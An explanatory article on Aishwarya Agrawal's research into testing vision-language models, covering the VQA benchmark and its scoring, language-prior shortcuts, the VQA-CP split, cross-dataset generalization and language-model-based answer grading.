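# Aishwarya Agrawal on testing vision-language AI

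## Who is Aishwarya Agrawal, and how did visual question answering become a test of AI?

Aishwarya Agrawal is a computer scientist who studies vision-language models, AI models that take images and text together, for example to answer a question about a photo. Agrawal is an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. According to Mila's online biography, *Aishwarya Agrawal*, Agrawal also works one day a week as a research scientist at Google DeepMind and worked there full-time from August 2019 to December 2020. Before joining DeepMind, Agrawal completed a PhD at Georgia Tech, working with Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh.

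Agrawal's PhD was about visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about an image. In 2015, Agrawal helped define the task and build the dataset, also named VQA, that made it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Much of Agrawal's later work examines what researchers can conclude about a model from a high score on a benchmark, starting with the VQA dataset.

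### Why researchers wanted a new test

In 2015 computer vision researchers mostly compared models by training them on a fixed list of categories, such as dogs and cats, and counting how often each model put new images in the right one. In an interview with Ella Scallan, *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning* (2026), Agrawal recalls being unhappy with this because a model could learn only the categories its builders had specified. Agrawal gives the example of a blind person who needs help with seeing. Speaking as such a user, Agrawal says, "my interactions would not be limited to a few categories". The person would want to ask about anything, in ordinary language, and get an answer.

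Antol and colleagues, including Agrawal, had the same motive when they introduced the task in *VQA* (2015), which names help for visually impaired people as a real-world use. They also proposed the task because they expected that answering questions would typically require a more detailed understanding of the image, and more complex reasoning, than writing captions, then a popular task. A generic caption can pass as correct, whereas a question can be about a detail in the background. Answers were also easier to score, because most are a word or two long and a program can check them, while nobody had a reliable way to score captions automatically.

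These motives conflict somewhat, because a blind user needs open-ended answers but automatic scoring works best with short ones. The first models also kept more of the old approach than the task's description suggests. According to the 2016 competition organisers' score file, *real_open-ended_dev-challenge.json*, their own best entry chose its answer from a list of 1,000, so it was still a classifier, with answers as its categories instead of animals.

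### The dataset and the score

The first version of the dataset had about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. About 200,000 of the images were photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. The other 50,000 were clip-art scenes, for researchers who wanted to work on reasoning without having to recognise objects in real photographs.

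Online crowdworkers wrote three questions for each image. The researchers tried several sets of instructions and settled on a story about a smart robot that could already name the objects, the scene and people's expressions. The workers had to stump the robot with a question that any human could easily answer while looking at the image. They wrote questions such as "What is the mustache made of?" (the answer was bananas) and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", along with simpler ones about colours and counts.

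Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. The authors wanted ten answers because people disagree, sometimes about the facts and sometimes only about the wording, as when one person writes "white" and another writes "off-white". On the photographs, people who saw the image agreed about 83% of the time by the dataset's measure. Agreement was above 95% on yes/no questions and much lower on questions with freer answers.

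That measure is VQA accuracy, the standard score for the task. For a given answer it is

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

An answer therefore earns full marks whether three people gave it or all of them did. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, before the scoring program compares a model's answer with the human answers, it puts them all in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", and removes most punctuation. To match, two answers must then be identical.

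To score a person's answer fairly, one has to compare it with the answers of the other nine people. To make models' scores comparable with people's, the program computes a model's score ten times, leaving out a different person each time, and takes the average.

Suppose two of the ten people called a sofa "tan" and the model also answers "tan". In eight of the ten rounds, both people are among the remaining nine, and the answer scores 2/3. In the other two rounds, one of them is missing, and it scores 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. By the same reasoning, an answer given by one person scores 0.3, by three people 0.9, and by four or more 1. A model can thus get full marks for an answer that four people gave, even if the other six disagreed. It gets nothing for "beige" if nobody typed that word, a fault that mattered more once models began to answer in their own words.

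### What a test score can show

Workers with the same instructions wrote VQA's training and test questions about photos from the same collection. This makes the test in-distribution, meaning that its items are new but come from the same source as the training data. A good result shows that a model can handle more of the same kind of material, but it is weaker evidence about anything else.

The images and questions often do change when a model is put to use. A blind person's photo of a kitchen shelf, with a question spoken aloud, differs from a COCO photograph with a question meant to stump a robot. Researchers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives. A test that includes such a shift is an out-of-distribution test.

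This matters so much for VQA because of shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that let a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, most people asked "What color is the banana?" would guess "yellow" before seeing any picture. That guess is the question's language prior, the answer that the wording alone makes likely. A model that looks at the banana has grounding, which means that it bases its answer on what the image shows. A model that always answers "yellow" has no grounding, but it gives the same answer for every yellow banana, so the two models will score nearly the same if nearly all the bananas in the test are yellow. Their scores would differ on a test with many green bananas.

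In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018) wrote that VQA models of the time were "heavily driven by superficial correlations in the training data" and lacked grounding in the images. They proposed a test designed so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

### The workshops, 2016 to 2021

During this research, Agrawal also helped run the competition that made VQA scores matter. Its organisers held a workshop every year from 2016 to 2021 at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. The VQA (2016) workshop page states two aims: to identify the best algorithms through a challenge, and to bring researchers together to share methods and views on where the field should go. Both aims remained in 2021, though the wording had changed slightly.

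Agrawal presented the results at the first workshop, announced the winners and analysed their entries. In 2017 Agrawal shared that job with Yash Goyal, who was then also at Virginia Tech. Agrawal recorded the welcome and closing remarks for the online 2020 and 2021 editions, according to the programmes in VQA's *Visual Question Answering and Dialog Workshop* (2020) and VQA's *Visual Question Answering Workshop* (2021).

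The competition's organisers published the training and validation questions with their answers, but withheld the answers to the test questions. Teams uploaded their models' predictions to a server, which returned a score. The VQA (2021) challenge rules divide the test set into four parts. Teams could use the first for debugging, with up to ten uploads a day. Outside that part, each team had one upload a day and five in all. The second part fed the public leaderboard and supplied the scores reported in research papers, and the third decided the winners. The organisers never released scores on the fourth, the reserve. They treated a much better score on the leaderboard part than on the reserve as a warning that a team had tuned its method to the leaderboard.

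These sensible precautions guarded against one kind of cheating, deliberate or not, but not against shortcuts. The reserve questions came from the same source as the others, so a model that always called bananas yellow would do as well on them as on the rest.

Scores rose quickly at first. In their slides for the 2018 workshop, Batra, Parikh and colleagues give the gain for each of the first three editions:

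| Edition | Dataset version | The winner is compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | v1.0 | the organisers' own baseline model | 8.45 |
| 2017 | v2.0 | the 2016 winner | 6.7 |
| 2018 | v2.0 | the 2017 winner | 3.4 |

The three figures should not be added together, because the first comes from the original dataset and a baseline the organisers built, while the other two compare one year's winner with the previous year's on v2.0. The organisers had rebalanced that version so that guessing from the question would work less often.

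The 2016 score file also shows that the first gain was very uneven across question types. The winning team, from UC Berkeley and Sony, scored 66.90 overall against the baseline's 58.45. It led by more than 14 points on questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, but by only about 3 points on each of the other two types. Counting had hardly improved, and the team's accuracy on number questions was still only 38.9%.

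### Ranking the models and doubting the ranking

Most of the 2018 results talk, with slides by the organisers Agrawal and Goyal, was about what the 40 teams' entries could not do. The winning entry, from Facebook AI Research, scored 72.41%. Agrawal and Goyal first removed every test question whose answer was the most common one in training for that type of question, and accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points. When they removed questions with either of the two most common answers, it fell by 15 to 16 points. Accuracy was also 12 to 13 points lower on questions whose combination of question and answer was new, even though each concept in it had appeared in training.

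These drops fit the suspicion that models relied on language priors, but they do not prove it, because questions with rarer answers may be harder for people as well as for models. The same slides include a more direct test, which uses pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. The 2017 winner scored 52.7% on these pairs, and the best 2018 entry scored 4.8 points higher, which was still well below the headline score.

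The organisers also invited speakers who doubted the whole exercise. The VQA (2017) programme lists Derek Hoiem of the University of Illinois on the "dangers and opportunities" of research with VQA, and Anton van den Hengel of the University of Adelaide on why VQA was "asking the wrong question". In 2021, He He of New York University spoke about overcoming the language prior, and Damien Teney of the Idiap Research Institute spoke about the limits of statistical learning, in a talk whose title included the question "Are we building a ladder to the moon?" Van den Hengel and Teney had both been on the team that won the 2017 competition, so a poor result there can't explain their doubts.

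The contests also began to address some of the doubts. In 2019 the workshop added a track on GQA, a dataset of 20 million image-question pairs. VQA's *Visual Question Answering and Dialog Workshop* (2019) describes its extra measures, which test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, valid and grounded in the image. Another new track, TextVQA, required models to read text in the image. Questions about signs and written words had been among the hard ones in the 2018 analysis. A track added in 2020 used VizWiz, a dataset of photos blind people had taken and questions they had asked aloud about their surroundings. This brought the competition closer to the user Agrawal describes in the interview. Crowdworkers had made up the questions for the first dataset, five years earlier.

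### A prize, and an estimate of progress

In 2025 the challenge series won the Mark Everingham Prize, which a committee of the engineering society IEEE gives for selfless contributions that benefit other computer vision researchers. Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal awarded Everingham Prize 2025* (2025) quotes the committee as honouring the series for "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research". The prize went to Agrawal, Goyal, Ayush Shrivastava, Batra, Parikh and their contributors, and the VQA website thanks 31 more people by name. The prize recognises service to the field and does not assess how well the challenge scores measure understanding.

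Agrawal is fairly positive about the long run on that second matter. In the 2026 interview, Agrawal puts the improvement on the VQA dataset at about 25% over ten years and calls it "very concrete evidence" of progress. The figure makes most sense as percentage points. If we subtract the yearly gains on v2.0 from the 2018 winner's score, the model from the 2015 paper would have scored about 55%. A relative gain of 25% would raise that to only about 69%, which the winners had already passed by 2018, while a gain of 25 points would raise it to about 80%.

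## Can a model score well without looking at the image?

*VQA*, the 2015 paper that introduced the VQA dataset, showed that a model could score well without the image. Without it, a program that always answered "yes" scored 29.66%, and one that gave the most common training answer for each type of question scored 37.54%. A neural network trained on questions alone reached 50.39%. Adding the image raised this by only about 7 points, to 57.75%.

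That gain varied by type of question. The image raised accuracy from 78.41% to 80.50% on yes/no questions and from 34.68% to 36.77% on questions with a number as the answer. On all other questions, such as those about colours and objects, accuracy rose from 30.03% to 43.08%.

People who answered without seeing the image scored 40.81%, nearly 10 points lower than the question-only network. They could draw on their general knowledge of the world, but the network probably gained its lead by learning which answers are common in this dataset.

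For some types of question, one answer is very common. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. One cause was that the crowdworkers could see the photo while they wrote the questions, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one.

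### Three tests of how models behave

The question-only scores show how well a model can do without the image, but not whether a model that receives the image uses it. To investigate this, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh studied three models in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016). The basic model combined the question with a single summary of the whole image. The other two used attention, which gives some parts of the image more weight than others, and one of them won the 2016 challenge.

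| | Basic model | Attention model | 2016 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the validation questions | 54.13% | 57.02% | 60.36% |
| Correlation of accuracy with distance from training items | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| Correlation of accuracy with unfamiliarity of the right answer | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.47 |
| Questions where half the words already gave the final answer | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Questions where at least half the images got the same answer | 56% | 42% | 40% |

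The researchers first tested whether models failed on novel items. For each test item, they found the most similar training items, measuring similarity in the model's combined representation of question and image. Accuracy fell as the distance to these neighbours grew, except in the 2016 winner, where the correlation was not significant. Distance alone predicted 67.5% of the basic model's mistakes. These figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used whichever number of neighbours gave the highest correlation.

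The link was stronger when they compared the correct answer with the answers to the neighbouring training items. In one example, the question was about the colour of some safety cones, which were green. The basic model had been trained on nearly the same question, but always with orange cones, and it got the answer wrong. It failed to combine cones with the colour green, though both had appeared in its training data.

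Next, the researchers gave the models only the beginning of each question. With half the words, the models kept 67% to 74% of their full accuracy, and for 40% to 49% of questions they gave the same answer as they did with the whole question. Settling on an answer early can be reasonable, since the opening of an English question often reveals what kind of answer it needs, but the object being asked about often comes at the end.

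For the last test, they took 263 questions that occurred with at least 25 different images each, and counted how often a model's answer stayed the same. Here too, some repetition is harmless. "What covers the ground?" repeatedly had the answer "snow" because people asked it only about snowy pictures. More worryingly, all three models were more accurate on questions where they gave the same answer for just over half the images than they were overall. The 2016 winner's accuracy was 73% on these questions, compared with 60.36% overall.

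Agrawal and colleagues called the models "myopic" and "stubborn" and said they often "jump to conclusions". They explained that they chose these words to make the findings easy to grasp, and were not claiming that the models were human-like. They also called the behaviour in some sense "correct", because training rewards a model for capturing its dataset's statistics, which these models had done. If so, the remedy is a different dataset or a different kind of model, and researchers soon tried both.

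### Pairs of similar images

Goyal and colleagues expanded the dataset by pairing questions with new images that changed the answer. They showed crowdworkers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2.0, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as before. Agrawal is not an author of their paper, but they thank Agrawal for helpful discussions.

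A model that ignores the image must give the same answer to both images in a pair, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Every model the researchers tested did worse on the new questions. The 2016 winner fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, with the largest loss on yes/no questions. Training on the full new dataset brought it back to 59.14%. The question-only network recovered less, ending at 43.01%, compared with 48.21% on the old dataset. The winner's lead over it grew from about 12 points to 16, which suggests that the image now mattered more.

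Still, 43% is high for a model with no image. Workers could not find a suitable second image for 22% of the questions, often because the object was small or the alternative was rare. They struggled to find a banana that was not yellow, for example, so some of the strongest language priors survived. The new dataset also kept the same mix of answers in training and testing, so a model could still gain by learning the most common answers for each type of question.

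### Changing the answers between training and testing

As an invented example, suppose 80% of the "What sport" questions in a training set have the answer "tennis", and a model learns to answer "tennis" every time, ignoring the image. It scores 80% on a test where 80% of the answers are "tennis", and 20% on a test where 20% are.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal and colleagues built such a test and called it VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They pooled VQA's training and validation questions, because the official test answers were secret, and grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group only if they have the same answer, such as "white".

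A program then assigned each whole group to either training or testing, until the test set held about a third of the data. It chose training groups that covered as many of the test set's words as possible. In the version made from VQA v2.0, 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training, not counting words like "is" and "the". The photos in both sets come from the same collection, so the two sets differ in their answers. For "What sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test.

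This is harsher than the toy example. Because groups never straddle the two sets, a program that always gives the most common training answer for the question type should score zero. It scored 8.76% only because the people who supplied the answers sometimes disagreed. The researchers trained and tested each model separately on the ordinary version and on VQA-CP:

| Model | VQA v2.0 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
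| Most common answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question-only network | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| 2015 network with the image | 51.61% | 19.73% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| 2016 challenge winner | 59.71% | 36.33% |

Every model lost more than 20 points. This is strong evidence that they had relied on answer frequencies, but the drop probably exaggerates how little they used the images. If nearly every training question that begins "Is there a" is answered "no", training does little to teach a model to answer "yes", however good its vision. The 2016 winner scored 41.01% on yes/no questions, worse than random guessing. That looks more like a learned habit that no longer fits the test questions than an inability to interpret images.

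### GVQA: separating recognition from guessing

In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a model called GVQA (Grounded Visual Question Answering). It separates recognising what is in the image from working out what sort of answer the question needs.

To answer "What color is the dog?", GVQA removes the opening words and passes the rest to a component that finds the relevant part of the image and lists what it recognises there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another component reads the full question but never receives the image, and it can predict only the category of the answer, in this case a colour. A final component combines the two outputs and answers "black". For a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", GVQA instead extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether shorts are among the things it recognised in the image.

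The researchers built GVQA on top of SAN, so SAN is the fair comparison. On VQA-CP v2, GVQA scored 31.30% against SAN's 24.96%, and it also outscored SAN on four other random versions of the split, by 7.14 points on average. But nearly all the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. On questions with neither a yes/no nor a number answer, accuracy rose only from 21.74% to 22.14%. The 2016 winner, which had no such safeguards but used more powerful image features, still scored higher overall than GVQA.

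GVQA also did worse than SAN on the ordinary dataset, by 3.78 points on v2.0. Some loss is to be expected, because the test rewards exploiting priors and GVQA was designed not to. The researchers still saw a use for priors, and suggested that later models could fall back on facts such as the sky usually being blue when uncertain about the image.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee trained existing models against a second network that predicted the answer from the question alone. Training penalised a model when those predictions were good and rewarded it when the image made its answer more certain. This raised SAN's score on VQA-CP v2 from 24.96% to 33.29% and that of a stronger model, UpDn, from 39.74% to 41.17%. Each model's score on the ordinary v2.0 questions fell by less than one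 point.

The method could go too far. In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) give examples of a model trained this way struggling with a question where it helps to know that mustard is yellow, and answering "beach" when the question called for an animal.

### Beating the new test by guessing

The main objection to this line of work concerns how researchers used VQA-CP. Teney and colleagues, including van den Hengel, another critic who had spoken at the VQA workshops, raise it in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020). They invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

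Researchers knew how VQA-CP had been built, although it was meant to imitate a situation where nobody knows what the test data will look like. Answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa, so a method can do well simply by avoiding the common training answers. VQA-CP also has no validation set, the separate set of questions normally used to adjust a model's settings, and most researchers adjusted their models on the test set instead. To check whether a method harmed ordinary performance, they usually retrained the model on VQA v2.0. Its answers are more balanced, so a model trained on it has less to avoid and the harm hardly shows.

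Teney and colleagues wrote a program that uses only the first few words of the question. It counts how often each answer follows those words in training, then picks an answer at random, weighting each by the inverse of its frequency. On VQA-CP v2 it scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, better than any of the published methods they compared. It got almost no other questions right, but its overall score of 31.81% was still slightly above GVQA's. They also took an ordinary VQA network and discarded its top answer to every question. Its yes/no accuracy on the VQA-CP test rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, while its overall accuracy on questions held out from the training set fell from 64.73% to 30.90%.

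Agrawal's own papers are partly open to these criticisms. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that there was no validation set and reported the best settings they had found. Their small overall gain with UpDn combined a rise from 42.27% to 65.49% on yes/no questions with a fall from 46.05% to 35.48% on questions with neither a yes/no nor a number answer. GVQA strips off the same opening words that its makers had used to divide the data, but this step explains only part of its advantage. On the version of VQA-CP made from the original dataset, GVQA scored 39.23% with the step and 33.55% without it, while SAN scored 26.88%.

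The objection weakens the case for the proposed fixes more than the evidence that models rely on common answers. The models in the table above came before VQA-CP, so their designers could not have tailored them to it, and their reliance on common answers agrees with what the 2016 study had found by other means. Teney and colleagues still wanted to keep VQA-CP as one benchmark among several. They advised researchers to test the same trained model on 8,000 questions held out from the training data, and to judge methods only on questions with neither a yes/no nor a number answer, which are much harder to guess. On those questions, GVQA scores 0.4 points higher than SAN, while adversarial training improves SAN by about 4 points.

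### Guessable questions in 2026

Language priors remain a problem for benchmarks, including VQA v2.0, which was meant to reduce them. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the data-curation company DatologyAI (2026) ran 27 vision-language models on 33 datasets with the images removed. The models had 1 to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They could answer more than 70% of the questions in VQA v2.0. For example, when asked "What color is the toilet?", a model replied that most toilets are white.

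DatologyAI arrived at the 70% for VQA v2.0 by counting a question as answerable without the image if at least one of the 27 models got it right. Yes/no questions, which made up 38% of the original dataset, pass this test almost automatically, because one model only has to guess "yes" and another "no". For multiple-choice tests, the company required several models to answer correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. Across the whole collection, it classed 54% of the questions as answerable without the image, ranging from 16% for diagrams and tables to 72% for general questions.

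A more direct measure is how much accuracy models lose without the image. They lost 60.2 points on counting and 42.3 points on locating objects from a description, but only 13.0 on mathematics and 14.9 on spatial reasoning. Some of the mathematics problems can be solved without their pictures, such as one that asks how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30. The loss on spatial reasoning was probably small because the models had little accuracy to lose. Even with the image, the best model got only 36.8% of DatologyAI's selected spatial questions right.

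DatologyAI also released cleaned versions of the tests, without the guessable questions and those with faulty labels or unreadable images. On the general tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.9% before the cleaning and 59.8% after it. Part of the drop may be because the remaining questions are harder. Guessing from the text had largely failed on these questions, yet the model still answered most of them correctly, which it could hardly have done without using the images.

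## Do scores hold up on other datasets, and can automatic scoring be trusted?

By March 2023 the best model on VQA v2.0, Google's PaLI, scored 84.3%. In their slides for the conference talk *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2023) said this did not mean the challenge was solved, and asked whether models were learning the task or only the dataset.

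Their evidence came from a study they had first released a year earlier, *Rethinking Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022), which trained models on one dataset and tested them on others. VQA-CP had changed the mix of answers between training and testing but kept the same collection of photos and the same style of question. In the new study, all three could change.

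### Training on one dataset, testing on another

The researchers used four datasets: VQA v2.0, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz. GQA's questions come from templates and often need several steps of reasoning. Visual Genome has free-form questions, but none with a yes/no answer. VizWiz is the collection of blind people's photos and spoken questions.

The researchers tested two models, ViLBERT (2019) and ALBEF (2021). Such models learn first from millions of captioned images (pretraining) and then from one VQA dataset (fine-tuning). Each model had a discriminative version, which picks its answer from a fixed list of common training answers, and a generative version, which writes its answer out. The researchers fine-tuned each version, with and without pretraining, on each of the four datasets separately and tested every resulting model on all four, for a total of 128 experiments.

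The table gives the accuracy of the pretrained generative version of ALBEF. All scores in a column are for the same test questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on VQA v2.0 | Tested on GQA | Tested on Visual Genome | Tested on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2.0 | 72.1% | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 47.1% |

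On every dataset, the model fine-tuned on that dataset did best, and the others scored 5 to 41 points lower. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the models were "largely learning the fine-tuning benchmark" rather than the general skill.

Some of these drops occur partly because the datasets call for different kinds of answers. The model fine-tuned on Visual Genome had not been trained on yes/no questions, and it scored 38.7 points lower on VQA v2.0 than the model fine-tuned on that dataset. When the researchers counted only questions whose answers were common in both training sets, the gap shrank to 9.6 points. In VizWiz, 28% of the questions are unanswerable, usually because the photo is blurred or misses the object. Models trained on other datasets never learn to label a question unanswerable, while those trained on VizWiz do it too often. After fine-tuning on VizWiz, ViLBERT called 65%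 of the Visual Genome questions unanswerable or unsuitable.

Other gaps changed little when the researchers applied the same restriction. On GQA, the model fine-tuned on VQA v2.0 was still 14.1 points behind. On VizWiz, it was 23.9 points behind, compared with 27.3 on all the questions. Missing answers therefore explain almost all of some drops but very little of others.

### Generative models, pretraining and the causes of failure

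The generative versions usually generalized better to a new dataset. For example, the researchers fine-tuned both versions of ALBEF on GQA and tested them on the Visual Genome questions with shared answers. The generative version scored 51.2% and the discriminative one 43.8%, although the two differed by less than 2 points when fine-tuned on Visual Genome itself. Agrawal and colleagues also argued that generative models are more practical, because nobody can list in advance every answer a blind user might need.

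Pretraining helped in almost all conditions, but using more images added little. With 4 million captioned images, the median gain was 4.9 points for generative ALBEF and 1.9 for the discriminative version. Increasing to 14 million images added a median of only 0.6 and 0.1 points, respectively. Even then, generative ALBEF scored 72.1% on VQA v2.0 and 49.6% on VQA-CP, so pretraining had not eliminated its reliance on common answers.

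To find out what else went wrong, the researchers read through samples of the failures, looking only at answers that occurred in both datasets. They named three causes in the models themselves:

- **Weak reasoning.** Questions in VQA v2.0 such as "Is the TV turned on?" did not prepare models for GQA questions such as "Is the cheese to the right or to the left of the empty plate?"
- **Answer priors.** ViLBERT, fine-tuned on Visual Genome, sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing for protection, even if the skateboarder wore nothing of the kind.
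- **Question format.** GQA asks "What animal...?", while Visual Genome asks "Who is holding the Frisbee?" ViLBERT fine-tuned on GQA was 47 points less accurate on questions with the answer "dog" when it moved to Visual Genome, and 43 points less accurate on "cat".

The researchers did not measure how much each cause contributed. As far as they knew, question format was the only cause that had not been reported before, and it is the biggest problem for anyone who reads a score as a measure of vision. The two datasets share many photos, and dogs look much the same in both, so much of that loss probably came from the wording of the questions.

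In May 2022 Agrawal gave a three-hour tutorial with Aida Nematzadeh, a co-author of the study, and Damien Teney, who had criticised how researchers used VQA-CP. Their outline, *Vision-Language Pretraining* (Agrawal, Teney and Nematzadeh, 2022), devotes 55 minutes to what lies "beyond statistical learning". They list learning from shortcuts and sensitivity to distribution shift among the "inherent limitations of the mainstream machine learning approach". They propose out-of-distribution data and pairs of examples with small differences as better tests, and introduce causal reasoning as a possible remedy.

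The 128 experiments don't justify the word "inherent". The larger ALBEF had learned from about 15 million captions, and Agrawal and colleagues left open whether training on billions would make models more robust.

Agrawal's emphasis changed soon afterwards. In slides from about 2023 for the talk *Advancing Multimodal Vision-Language Learning*, Agrawal put out-of-distribution generalization first among the field's challenges. The three challenges Agrawal lists in the version from about 2024 include "robust automatic evaluation" but not out-of-distribution generalization.

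### Correct answers marked wrong

One reason for the new emphasis had already appeared in the cross-dataset study. VQA accuracy requires an exact match with a human answer. A model trained on the same dataset learns the usual phrasing of its answers, but a model trained on another dataset may output "table" where the expected answer is "on table", or "helmet" where it is "helmets", and score zero.

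To measure the effect, the researchers asked people to grade ViLBERT's answers to 10,000 questions from each dataset except VizWiz, where 1,440 remained after they removed the unanswerable ones. Five people judged each answer, and it counted as correct if at least four accepted it. Human grading raised measured accuracy by as much as 33.5 points over automatic scoring. The increase was usually larger when a model was tested on a dataset it hadn't been trained on, and larger for the generative version, whose wording varies more.

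So the automatic score understated what the models could do, and part of the cross-dataset drop was an artefact of scoring. The 2023 slides give six gaps that remained for generative ViLBERT after human grading, ranging from 2.2 to 20.6 points and averaging 10.8. By string matching, ALBEF's gaps among the three datasets other than VizWiz average 23.7 points in the table above, and generative ViLBERT's gaps on questions with shared answers average 15.7. These comparisons are imperfect because the first involves a different model and the second covers only some of the questions. Together they suggest that roughly half to two-thirds of the drop was real.

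Human grading is also noisy. The five graders split three to two on 32% of the questions, often because the question was ambiguous or badly phrased.

### LAVE: asking a language model to grade

People are too slow and expensive to grade every experiment, so researchers rely on automatic metrics, programs that score a model's output in place of a human judge. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) proposed a better one in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. They first collected 400 answers that at least four of five people had accepted but VQA accuracy had scored below 0.5, and sorted them by what had gone wrong. Four kinds of failure were common, and some answers showed more than one:

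| Kind of failure | Example | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several valid answers | What are the sticks for? "Balance", "pushing" or "skating" | 34.25% |
| The answer has more or less detail, or more words | "On the right" and "right" | 27.75% |
| The answer is a synonym or close to one | "Field", "plains" and "grassland" | 21% |
| The question is vague or faulty, or the answer is generic | How many sheep are there? "Many" | 18% |

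Of the roughly 22,100 answers in the full test set, 16.3% had a low VQA accuracy even though people accepted them. Only 1.7% had a high VQA accuracy but were rejected by people.

The new metric, LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), gives a language model instructions, eight graded examples, the question, the human reference answers and the answer to be graded. The language model writes a short justification and then a rating: 1 for an incorrect answer, 2 for an ambiguous or incomplete one, and 3 for a correct one. A program converts these ratings to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

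One photo shows a boat on a street, and the question is "What is ironic about this photo?" The human-written reference answers included "boat on dry land" and "no water". A model's answer, "there is a boat on the street", got 0 under VQA accuracy because none of the reference answers matched it exactly. The language model used for scoring rated the answer 3, which converts to a score of 1, and its written explanation was that the answer captured the irony.

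The researchers checked LAVE by measuring the rank correlation between its scores and people's judgments, where 100 means that both put the answers in the same order. LAVE with GPT-3.5 reached 68.91 overall, compared with 60.13 for VQA accuracy. With Flan-T5, an openly available language model, it reached 64.99. BERTScore, an older metric that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, reached only 31.47. Such metrics can easily give "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" nearly the same score.

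The gain was largest on Visual Genome questions, which have only one reference answer for string matching to use. For answers by the generative model BLIP-2, the correlation rose from 41.19 to 60.19. For the older model BLIP, which gave more wrong answers, LAVE with GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than string matching in three of four comparisons. Mañas and colleagues traced this to GPT-3.5 grading too leniently. For example, it accepted "refrigerator" as an answer to "What does this device generally do?"

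LAVE also never receives the image, so it can recognise a rewording of a listed answer but cannot verify a true answer about another part of the scene. The researchers added a description of the image to the prompt, but this made little difference overall.

### Wrong captions with high scores

Scoring can also fail by giving high marks to output that is wrong. Several newer metrics for image captions don't need reference captions written by people. CLIPScore, for example, uses a model called CLIP to turn the image and the caption into lists of numbers, then scores the caption by how similar the two lists are. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) tests CLIPScore and two other metrics, UMIC and PAC-S.

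Agrawal's 2024 slides include a photo of a book called *Topology*. CLIPScore gave the caption "The title of the book is topology" 0.62 and "The title of the book is muffin" 0.74. UMIC gave the true caption 0.19 and the false one 0.62.

To test this at scale, Ahmadi and Agrawal took questions from VQA v2.0 that ALBEF had answered incorrectly. A language model turned each question into two captions, one with the correct answer and one with ALBEF's answer, so the captions shared most of their words and the mistake was plausible. On 38,383 such pairs, the three metrics failed to rank the correct caption higher about 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People chose the wrong caption in 15.4% of the 2,000 pairs they compared. Some captions were flawed (reviewers rejected 255 of a sample of 2,000), but that can't explain why people did so much better than the metrics.

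All three metrics had agreed well with people on earlier tests, but those tests rarely involved separating captions this similar. In one widely used dataset, the word overlap between correct and incorrect captions was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 here.

In controlled tests, the metrics gave higher scores to captions that mentioned larger objects, and they handled negation poorly. Word order barely affected CLIPScore. In the slides, "There is a pizza" has a CLIPScore of 0.72 and "A there pizza is" has 0.74, while UMIC's score falls from 0.34 to 0.18.

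### Cultural expectations in generated images

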